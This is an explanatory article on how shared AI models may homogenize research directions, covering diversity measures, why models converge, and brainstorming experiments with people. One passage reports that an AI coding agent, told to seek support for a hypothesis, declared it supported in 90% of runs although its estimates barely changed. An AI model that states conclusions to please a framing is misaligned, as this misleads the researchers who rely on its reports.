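# Homogenization of research directions when researchers brainstorm with the same AI models

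## What it means for a field's research directions to converge

Homogenization of research directions is a fall in the variety of problems and approaches that researchers in a field pursue. Concern about it has grown since researchers began using large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, to come up with project ideas. A handful of companies supply the models that most people use, so researchers who have never met may put the same question to the same system and get answers that are sensible but overlap.

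In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of convergence on a small scale. They gave a version of Claude the biographies and publication titles of 24 researchers, eight each from medical AI, video understanding and efficient AI (making models cheaper to run), and asked it once per researcher for a future research direction. Twenty researchers got a direction of their own. The other four formed two pairs with matching suggestions, both about uncertainty quantification in clinical image analysis, which means estimating how far to trust a model's reading of a scan.

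The suggestions were reasonable. On a rubric for how well a direction fits a researcher, they averaged 0.765 for the person who received them and 0.594 for the other researchers in the sample. An overlap of four people out of 24 is modest, and the pilot didn't compare the suggestions with directions the same 24 people chose unaided, so it doesn't show whether the model caused the overlap.

Rating ideas one at a time would not have revealed those two pairs, because collective diversity, meaning how different a group's ideas are from one another, is a property of the set. Suppose a panel scores 24 proposals out of ten and the best one gets a nine. If all 24 researchers adopted that proposal, the average score would rise to nine and the collective diversity would fall to zero. Experiments on brainstorming with a model often find a milder version of this effect. The field would lose coverage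 of its hypothesis space, the set of explanations, problems and approaches that it could investigate. Nobody has a list of that set, so studies measure how spread out the proposed ideas are rather than what fraction of the possible ones they cover.

Individual researchers may have little reason to avoid convergence. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that rank job candidates using either a shared algorithm or a less accurate private evaluator. They showed that the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the others do, even though the firms as a group would do better if all of them used their private evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in that model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". The model is only an analogy for research, because two labs can work on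 the same problem but two firms can't hire the same person.

### Measuring how varied a set of ideas is

Most studies compare ideas by embedding similarity. A language model assigns each text a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and around 0 if the texts are unrelated. Two ideas count as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) set the threshold at 0.8 in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, and Xu and colleagues used the same value for their 24 researchers.

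The similarity threshold for counting two ideas as duplicates is a convention, and it doesn't carry over from one embedding model to another. *HindSight* (2026), which matches generated ideas to later papers, uses an embedding model that gives pairs of AI papers similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 would count nearly every pair as duplicates, so *HindSight* sets it at 0.96.

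The way similarities are summarized also matters. In a larger test with 95 AI researchers, Xu and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.331 over all pairs of suggestions, but a mean of 0.704 between each suggestion and its closest neighbour. The gap is large because duplicates barely change an average over all pairs. With 24 ideas, for example, there are 276 pairs, so raising the similarity of two pairs from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise the overall mean by less than 0.004. Similarity also rose with the size of the group in this test, since each idea in a larger group has more ideas it might resemble. A similarity score therefore means little without knowing how similar the ideas of a comparable group would be without the model.

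*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into three components: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). A field can narrow on any of these. Its researchers can abandon some directions, crowd into a few and leave only one or two people on each of the others, or keep the same number of directions while those become more alike. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on data in which they varied one component at a time. Several measures beat the most commonly used one, the mean distance between pairs, on all three components.

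For balance there is a simple number that needs no embeddings. Sort the researchers by direction and write p₁, p₂ and so on for the share working on each. The effective number of directions is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two researchers picked at random are working on the same direction. If ten directions each have a tenth of the field, the sum is 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If the shares are unequal, the effective number is lower. It equals the number of equally popular directions that would give the same sum.

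The formula requires deciding what counts as one direction, and it treats all directions as equally different from one another. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) avoids both problems by computing an effective number from the similarities between items, so a score of m means "as diverse as m completely dissimilar items". *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains that this method doesn't require knowing how common each type is. However, any fault in the similarity measure carries over into the score.

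### A field of 100 researchers

Suppose a field has 100 directions and 100 researchers, each of whom picks one independently. If all directions are equally likely, the effective number of directions is 100, and any given direction goes unpicked with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The field therefore tries about 63 of its 100 directions.

Now suppose everyone consults the same model, which favours five directions. Each of the five has a 10% chance of being a given researcher's pick, and the other 95 share the remaining half equally, at about 0.53% each. Researchers will almost certainly pick all five favourites. Each of the others has a 59% chance of going unpicked, so about 39 of them get tried, for a total of 44. The sum of squares is 5 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.0053², or about 0.0526, so the effective number is 19.

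| How the researchers choose | Directions tried (expected) | Effective number | Chance that two researchers share a direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 directions equally likely | 63 | 100 | 1% |
| Half the researchers use the model | 56 | 48 | 2.1% |
| All of them use the model | 44 | 19 | 5.3% |

The number of directions tried falls by less than a third, while the effective number falls by four fifths. The first number stays high because many directions still have one researcher each, but half the field now works on only five. All 100 directions still have a positive probability of being chosen in every row.

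The effective numbers in the table are calculated from the underlying probabilities. Someone who could see only the 100 actual choices would calculate roughly 50 for the top row and 16 for the bottom row, because some researchers will pick the same direction by chance. This is another reason to compare against a baseline.

### Wording, topic, method and conclusion

Researchers can converge in how they write, what they study, how they study it, or what they conclude. The available evidence suggests that they can fairly easily converge in one of these ways without converging in the others. People who worry about homogenization often don't make these distinctions. *Doom Researching* (2026), for example, predicts that a community relying on the same AI systems will converge on "a smaller set of hypotheses, methods, and conclusions", as if all three would narrow together.

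Convergence in wording is the easiest kind to produce and probably the least important for a field's progress. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews studies in which texts polished by a model, including academic abstracts, became more alike in writing complexity. The ideas in those texts could still have been as varied as before.

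A similarity score can also overstate the variety of a set of documents that describe one method in different vocabularies. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts checked 50 model-written research documents for plagiarism. They found that a significant portion restated existing work in ways that looked original, and that the embedding-based search tested in the study was inadequate for catching this. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues more generally that which differences matter depends on the task, and that generic measures of vocabulary or embedding distance can miss them.

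Research groups can also share a topic but approach it quite differently. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The proposals agreed with the papers on the problem and the motivation far more often than on the approach or the research plan. Large studies of the published record mostly measure topics. For example, the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports a 4.63% drop in the volume of topics studied, but that figure doesn't measure changes in methods.

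The clearest evidence for keeping method and conclusion apart comes from social science. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a dataset that 73 human teams had already analysed, and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the analysis 20 times from scratch. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code ran almost three times as many statistical models as Codex. The estimates nevertheless stayed close to the human ones. (There was an exception. On a composite measure of support for social policy, both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction, perhaps because they built the composite in a more uniform way.)

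Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. A shared framing can evidently make stated conclusions agree even if neither the methods nor the estimates have converged.

These differences affect how worrying convergence is. When many teams reach the same conclusion by different methods, their agreement is good evidence, but if they all used the same method, they may all be making the same mistake. The psychologist Molly Crockett, interviewed by Scientific American, compared this to planting a single crop, which is efficient until a pest arrives that can destroy the whole harvest. Convergence in topic does a different kind of harm, because it leaves some problems with nobody working on them.

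### From a model's answers to a narrower field

Similar answers from a model don't by themselves narrow a field. Several things have to hold together.

For research directions to converge, the model has to give similar output to different researchers, and they have to act on it. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, expect the output to be similar, on the grounds that models favour well-known methods and highly cited papers and so push their users towards the same framings and baselines. But a researcher who asks for ten ideas, dislikes all of them and goes back to their own doesn't add to the convergence. In the middle row of the table, where half the field ignores the model, the effective number is 48 instead of 19.

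Researchers differ in training, equipment and unfinished projects, and their directions converge only if these differences also fail to offset the model's tendencies. The evidence on this is mixed. When Xu and colleagues replaced short biographies with detailed profiles of each researcher's past work, tools and open problems, the mean similarity of nearest neighbours went from 0.704 to 0.706, which is no improvement. But in one comparison by Zhong and colleagues, agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite that knew only their general area scored about 17 out of 100 for the diversity of their ideas, while agents that started from assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals scored 53. Human papers scored 85. Varying the starting question seems to increase diversity more than describing the researcher more fully, but the two experiments used different measures, so I wouldn't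 rely on the comparison.

Finally, a field converges only if its community doesn't correct the crowding. Newcomers have reason to avoid a crowded direction, since somebody else will probably publish first, and funders can pay for neglected work. Peer review is a weaker safeguard because, as *Doom Researching* points out, reviewers can only choose among the ideas that people submit. However, Feng and Liu argue that AI agents make ideas much easier to try, so researchers can test long shots they would once have dropped. If that effect is large, a field could cover more of its hypothesis space even as researchers crowd into its most popular directions.

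We can infer little about the other steps from evidence about one of them. To show that similar answers from two chatbots make a field's research converge, someone would also have to show that researchers followed those answers and that nothing later undid the effect. The steps can also feed back into one another. Sourati and colleagues describe a loop in which people absorb a model's patterns and then write the text that companies use to train the next model.

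### When convergence is justified

Fields also converge because researchers learn what works. If one approach keeps working and its rivals keep failing, researchers should move to it, and the effective number of directions should fall. Changes in the world can draw researchers to the same topic too, even if no model recommended it. The Living Library's *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture* criticizes the way every psychology project now finds an "AI angle", but acknowledges that the shift is understandable given how consequential the technology is. Sourati and colleagues also accept that diversity makes coordination and communication harder, and that some standardization helps.

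An idea isn't good just because it's unusual. Zhong and colleagues ran blinded reviews in which experts gave the lowest marks to the model proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Adding such proposals to a field would raise its measured diversity without helping it much.

The fall from 100 to 19 in the example isn't bad in itself. If the five favoured directions are far more promising than the other 95, a field that puts half its people on them may be better off. The effective number doesn't measure how promising the directions are. Judging the fall also requires knowing whether researchers tested the alternatives before dropping them, and whether they would have agreed without the shared advice. If a hundred researchers separately settle on the same direction, an outsider has a fairly strong reason to take it seriously, but if they all took it from the same model's suggestions, their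 agreement is much closer to one opinion.

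## Why different models and repeated queries return similar ideas

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

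exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

where T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned in training, and a lower T concentrates the draw on the highest scores.

For a given prompt, a language model assigns each possible answer a fixed probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Two researchers who type the same prompt into separate conversations get two independent draws from this distribution. The model normally has no record of the first conversation during the second, so it can't steer the second researcher away from an idea it gave the first. If an idea has a 40% chance of coming up, about 40% of the researchers who use that prompt will receive it.

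Word frequency alone doesn't explain which answers models favor. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", generally eight times each, and asked for one word. When the prompt asked for a vegetable, 92% of the 828 answers were "carrot" and only four were "potato", although "potato" is more frequent in ordinary text. The most frequent candidate word was the top answer in only 14 of the 96 categories.

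Repeated samples from a model are less varied than answers from different people. Sampling from a single distribution doesn't by itself cause this, because if a model reproduced the full spread of people's answers, 24 samples from it would be about as varied as answers from 24 strangers. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) found that the gap arises partly because each person starts from a different part of human knowledge, whereas separate samples from a model all draw on the same pooled knowledge. An epidemiologist and a materials scientist who think about the same problem will remember different papers, but two samples from a model have no such difference in background unless the prompts supply one.

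### How post-training can sharpen the distribution

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers, and continues with preference training, which makes answers more probable if people prefer them or a reward model (a model that predicts people's ratings) scores them higher.

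Preference training can narrow the output even if every rater is trying to reward quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Verbalized Sampling* (2026), attribute part of the problem to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour text that sounds familiar. Suppose the training maximizes reward but penalizes departures from the starting model, with β as the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, an answer with starting probability p and reward r has a new probability proportional to p × exp(r/β). If the taste for familiar text adds α log p to the reward, then among equally good answers the new probability is proportional to

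p^(1 + α/β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever α is positive, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. For example, four ideas that raters consider equally good might start with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. An exponent of 2 changes these to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, and an exponent of 3 changes them to 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%.

Some related evidence suggests that reward models handle equally good answers badly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well among answers that people had rated about equally. Training on such scores could push a model towards one of several equally good answers. The study didn't test whether the errors favour familiar answers, as typicality bias would predict.

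### How much post-training is to blame

Preference training doesn't seem to cause most of the convergence, because two families of open models already gave similar answers before that stage. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers published a copy of each model after every training stage. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, the answers to most prompts already had a mean similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only modestly. The set of prompts with the most uniform answers also changed little from stage to stage.

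Fortier and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning creates the convergence or brings out something the base model had already learned. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that taught it the format "[topic] is a [something]". None of these covered the five topics in the test or used the comparisons under study. The fine-tuned model still had a dominant comparison for four of the five topics.

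Next they added one example for each test topic. When it used the comparison that the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common one, it reached only 1% to 12%. Implausible examples had no visible effect. After training on "Time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. (Five to seven copies of an implausible example were enough to teach it.)

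The most direct test used base models, which have no fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to complete a metaphor about time, and it produced varied comparisons, including to a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87% of the answers compared time to a river.

This is good evidence that convergence starts before post-training, but it is limited to metaphors on five topics and comes mostly from small models. Base models may also have learned from web pages that contain chatbot answers, so some of the convergence that seems to come from pretraining may have started in another model's post-training. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for one of their models, Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge.

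Parikh repeated the stage-by-stage comparison with one-word answers and got a similar result. In the largest OLMo model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 57% by the end of training. The base models already favoured the most common answer, ranking it first among about six popular answers in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

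However, Parikh also found a case where training seems to have done more than reveal an existing tendency. When asked to "pick a word", the OLMo base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the top answer, at 14%, and later training stages reduced it to 2%. The amount of convergence also depends on how a model is post-trained. Two DeepSeek models that share a base, V3-0324 and V3.2, had different top answers in 40 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 was among the most unusual models in the census.

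Pretraining therefore seems to determine which answers are popular and roughly how they rank, while post-training determines how strongly the model concentrates on them. Typicality bias acts mostly through preference data, so it probably explains less than half of the convergence in these open models. The balance could differ in commercial models, whose developers don't publish the intermediate stages. Parikh cites other work that used a different measure and traced the loss of variety to preference training.

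### Why models from different companies overlap

Researchers who use different companies' models may still get similar ideas because the models have a lot in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgments with people's, lists the similarities as overlapping web data such as Common Crawl, the same basic architecture, the same next-token prediction task and similar post-training. Emily Wenger made a stronger claim about the data in a Duke University article, saying that commercial models have all learned from "the entirety of the internet".

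The base-model experiment provides some evidence that shared pretraining data is a cause. Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 come from different developers, but all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. However, only OLMo and Qwen usually compared time to a thief.

Models also learn from one another's output. The Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) describes how this happens by accident when people post a model's text online and other developers collect it as training data. Developers also do it deliberately when they use an existing model to write training examples for a new one. If the older model often gives a particular answer, the newer one can learn to do the same.

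It isn't clear how much copying between companies makes their models more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures and found that a single model's repeated answers had become more similar, but that similarity between different models had not increased. If copying were steadily making companies' models more alike, similarity between them should have risen, unless something else offset it. The paper also found that current models tend to say similar things in different words, so the overlap may be easy to miss when reading answers side by side.

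### The Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

The best-known evidence for overlap comes from Jiang and colleagues, who collected about 26,000 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot, 15% of which asked for brainstorming or ideas. They gave 100 of the queries to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers by embedding similarity. The main results cover 25 of the models.

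When a single model answered the same query repeatedly, the mean similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, mean similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies on different continents, scored 0.81 and used some identical phrases when describing the same line of phone cases. In the study's leading example, the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers appeared to form two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver.

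These numbers need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be much more similar than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the original data, which Jiang and colleagues had shared for 43 of the models. They used pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In one analysis they found these pairs by having a language model label the ideas, and in another by clustering the embeddings.

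The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 with the labels and 0.72 with the clusters, and between 20% and 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold. In one of the original study's tests, 61% of all same-prompt pairs passed it. So two answers score as similar partly because they address the same question, but that doesn't explain all of the similarity.

That excess shows that the models' answers often repeat an idea, but not that they do so more often than people's answers would, since a group of people would repeat ideas too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models. The river is also an old and very popular metaphor for time, so a model that often produces it may be imitating people accurately.

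The claim that models' metaphors for time fall into two clusters held up poorly. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many other metaphors appeared less often. Some answers offered several metaphors. In the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. But one dominant idea with a few rare alternatives isn't much better for a field than two ideas. Among answers that used only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors, calculated from entropy, was only 1.86.

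The finding that one model's separate answers resemble each other also holds for the new set of models, where the mean similarity was 0.805, close to the original result. The evidence that different models converge is weaker. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each query came from about eight models on average. Complete separation between models would give one, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that complete mixing would give about 22, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 independent writers.

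### Are models less varied than people?

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests: finding unusual uses for common objects, writing a chain of associated words, and listing ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, they kept seven models, one from each developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity.

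Individually, the models did about as well as the people, scoring slightly higher on two tests and lower on the third. As a group, they were less varied than the people on all three. The final version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reports the same main conclusion.

| Comparison | Measure | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wenger and Kenett, unusual uses | Mean distance between answers | 0.459 | 0.738 |
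| Wenger and Kenett, word chains | Mean distance between answers | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Wenger and Kenett, unrelated words | Mean distance between answers | 0.665 | 0.819 |
| Parikh, 20 categories | Share of the most common answer | 69% | 36% |
| Parikh, 14 categories, one vote per model | Effective number of answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

Some of the gap between models and people comes from the form of their answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the distances (one minus the cosine similarity) rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halved the gap. Five models from the Llama family differed from each other almost as much as models from separate companies did, with mean distances of 0.441 and 0.445. Switching to another company's model may therefore add little variety, at least on this test.

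The one-word census avoids the problem with embeddings because two answers either match or they don't. Across the 105 models, "oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "pick a word". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. Models that didn't give the most common answer tended to give the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

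To compare the models with people, Parikh used an older survey in which American students listed members of various categories, counting only the first item on each list. Only 31% of the students named oak first. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of them, but the models gave it three times in 828 answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. "Country" was the clearest exception, since 66% of the students named the United States and the models almost never did. People who live in the same place can give the same answer for reasons that don't apply to a model.

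The students' answers date from around 2004, and the students were making lists, so the two groups didn't do quite the same task. A more varied group of people would probably have made the gap larger. The bigger limitation is that naming a tree takes no specialist knowledge, while a research proposal has to fit a problem, a method and the available equipment. The census shows that models share default answers when a prompt gives them no other basis for choosing.

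### Estimating the loss before people use a model

Experiments with human participants are slow, and each new model would need another one. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, proposed an estimate that needs only a sample of the model's answers and a sample of answers from people working without it. Let A be the average similarity between two of the model's answers, and H the same average for people, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The diversity ratio is

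(1 − A) / (1 − H)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a lower ratio means they are less varied. Dividing by the human figure accounts for tasks that leave little room for variety no matter who does them.

Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, phone slogans and unusual uses for objects. All nine combinations of model and task scored below 1, with GPT-5.4 on slogans the lowest at 0.18. About 50 samples per prompt were enough for a stable estimate, so the method takes little additional work once the human answers exist.

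The size of the deficit depends heavily on what counts as similar. On the unusual-uses task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.31 when similarity was measured with embeddings, but 0.72 when Azad and Baten counted answers as similar only if they named the same underlying use. The second score is probably more relevant to research ideas because it measures repeated ideas rather than similar descriptions.

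They also model what happens as more people adopt the same model. If X other people use it and the excess similarity is D = A − H, the expected cost to one user is

V × (1 − exp(−X × D))

where V is the value of having a distinctive idea. For GPT-5.4's slogans, D is 0.331, so ten other users would cost someone about 96% of that value. That figure shouldn't be taken literally. The formula treats D as the probability that another user's output makes one's own redundant, but a difference in embedding similarity isn't a probability. The method also ignores what people do with the suggestions, and Azad and Baten didn't test it on scientific hypotheses.

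### What raising the temperature does

Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. If a model chose among the four ideas from earlier in a single draw, raising T from 1 to 2 would change their probabilities from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 33%, 28%, 23% and 16%. The same change would exactly undo a typicality exponent of 2. The order of the ideas wouldn't change, so the most likely idea would still come up most often.

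A model makes hundreds of draws per answer, and temperature affects all of them. Only a few may determine the idea, so much of the randomness added by a higher temperature affects only the wording. A higher temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely, and if it is raised far enough, the text stops making sense. Many systems therefore discard unlikely tokens before each draw. A common rule, top-p sampling at 0.9, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This can remove tokens that would lead to rare ideas as well as those that would produce nonsense.

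Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with a different rule, min-p, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that changes to training would also be needed. Schaeffer and colleagues object that no one has shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They also found that rewording the prompt raised the measured variety.

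Raising the temperature increases variety somewhat. Azad and Baten found a higher diversity ratio at the highest temperature they tried than at the lowest in all nine combinations of model and task. But it doesn't change which answers a model is most likely to give. In the census, a community-tuned model called WizardLM-2 gave unusual answers at a temperature of 1 but was one of the most conventional models at 0, so its variety came from the higher temperature. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, had a different default, answering "gouda" to the cheese prompt in all eight runs, where most models gave cheddar.

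Users may not be able to change the temperature anyway. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models gave answers that varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

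## What experiments found when people brainstormed with a model

Several experiments have compared people who brainstorm with a model to people who don't, to test whether the similarity among a model's suggestions carries over into people's own ideas. In most of them, access to a model led to ideas that were rated higher individually but were less varied collectively. One large experiment found that AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied. Its result probably differed because it used a different kind of comparison group.

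### Better stories that resembled each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups, which could ask GPT-4 for no story ideas, one idea or up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary that GPT-4 wrote in response to a fixed prompt, and writers couldn't paste it into their story. About 88% of the writers who could ask for ideas requested at least one.

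Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Access to one AI idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Ratings of usefulness, meaning the story's suitability for its audience and its prospects of becoming a published book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0% respectively. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ between groups.

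The less creative writers gained the most. All the writers had first taken the unrelated-words test that Wenger and Kenett also used. Among the low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7%, usefulness by 11.5% and ratings of how well written the story was by up to 26.6%. This brought them level with the high scorers, whose ratings hardly changed.

To measure collective diversity, Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of all the others in its condition. On a scale with a maximum of 100, access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to up to five raised it by 0.72. These increases equal 11% and 9% of the range of scores among the unaided stories, which was 8.1 points. It's hard to tell from these numbers whether a reader would notice the difference. Offering up to five ideas instead of one didn't reduce similarity much,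 presumably because all five came from the same model and the same prompt.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, similar to the one facing the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model. The raters had little chance to penalize the similarity because each read only six stories, two per topic. A reviewer who sees a few grant proposals at a time is in a similar position.

### Varied lists that overlap

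Each of those writers produced a single story, so we can't tell from that experiment whether the model narrowed each person's thinking or gave everyone similar starting points. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, separated these possibilities by asking each person for many ideas. They analysed results from 33 participants, who used ChatGPT for some tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with vague advice such as "Turn it upside down", for others. The tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun and predicting what would happen if gravity became very weak. Participants had eight minutes per task and were told to think of ideas that nobody else would. The model was GPT-3.5, in versions from May and August 2023.

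Ideas produced with ChatGPT were closer to the group's average than ideas produced with the cards (a mean distance of 0.24 compared with 0.28). But each person's own list was about equally varied with either tool. Both results can be true because a model could give everyone the same ten ideas, all very different from one another, which would make each person's list varied but identical to everyone else's.

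ChatGPT also helped people produce about 15% more ideas, spread over 27% more categories. A researcher who saw those gains could reasonably conclude that the model had broadened their thinking, because they couldn't see how their list overlapped with other people's.

The evidence for narrowing in this experiment is fairly thin, though. The difference between the groups' distances only just reached statistical significance, and Anderson and colleagues found no detectable difference in the number of ideas that only one participant had. The experiment also had no condition in which people used neither tool, so it can't show how ChatGPT compares with unaided thinking.

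Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, found greater overlap. They reanalysed experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, who had asked people for ideas such as gifts or new uses for household items. Participants worked with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and each submitted one idea. According to *New in Nature*, a summary by the Mack Institute, which Terwiesch co-directs, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. The comparisons came from only five experiments, so they aren't all independent.

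In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people without ChatGPT were all unique. The shared name can't be an artefact of how embeddings measure similarity. But the toy task is the most striking example from the five experiments, and one of the others showed no clear drop in variety. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, the researchers' explanation is that that task may have left little room for variety.

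This work used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Axios' *Study* (2025). GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but far less varied than people's.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, collected about 3,400 ideas from 844 volunteers, many of them readers of a newsletter for creative professionals. Participants came up with creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. Before writing each idea, they ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, all six examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many came from GPT-3.5, with or without a label identifying them as AI ideas.

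Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more varied, whether or not the examples were labeled as AI-generated. Seeing only a few had little or no effect. The creativity of individual ideas, which Ashkinaze and colleagues scored with a model trained to predict human originality ratings, didn't change in any condition.

They explain the increase by what happened in the control condition. Participants were arranged in chains of 20, and each person's idea became an example for the people who came next. In the chains without AI, people drew on each other's ideas, which became more alike as the chain went on, but this didn't happen in the chains with many AI examples. The model's ideas seem to have interrupted the convergence.

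| Experiment | Model | How participants got AI ideas | Comparison | Collective diversity with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doshi and Hauser | GPT-4 | Requested up to one or five story ideas | People writing alone | Lower |
| Anderson and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Talked freely with ChatGPT | The same people using cards | Lower |
| Meincke and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Used ChatGPT to produce one idea | People with a search engine or no help | Lower in 37 of 45 comparisons |
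| Ashkinaze and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Saw AI ideas as examples | People who saw earlier participants' ideas | Higher with many AI examples |

The comparison group is probably the most important difference. People who work separately and unaided start with varied ideas, so a shared source can easily make their ideas more alike. People who have been reading each other's ideas have already lost some of that variety, so ideas from outside the group can increase it.

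That may not be the whole explanation. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found higher diversity when they pooled all the ideas from a condition, which came from separate chains that could not influence each other. How people encounter the ideas may also matter. Their participants ranked the model's suggestions as examples and then had to come up with an idea themselves, without ever asking the model a question. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a toy idea can submit the one it gives them.

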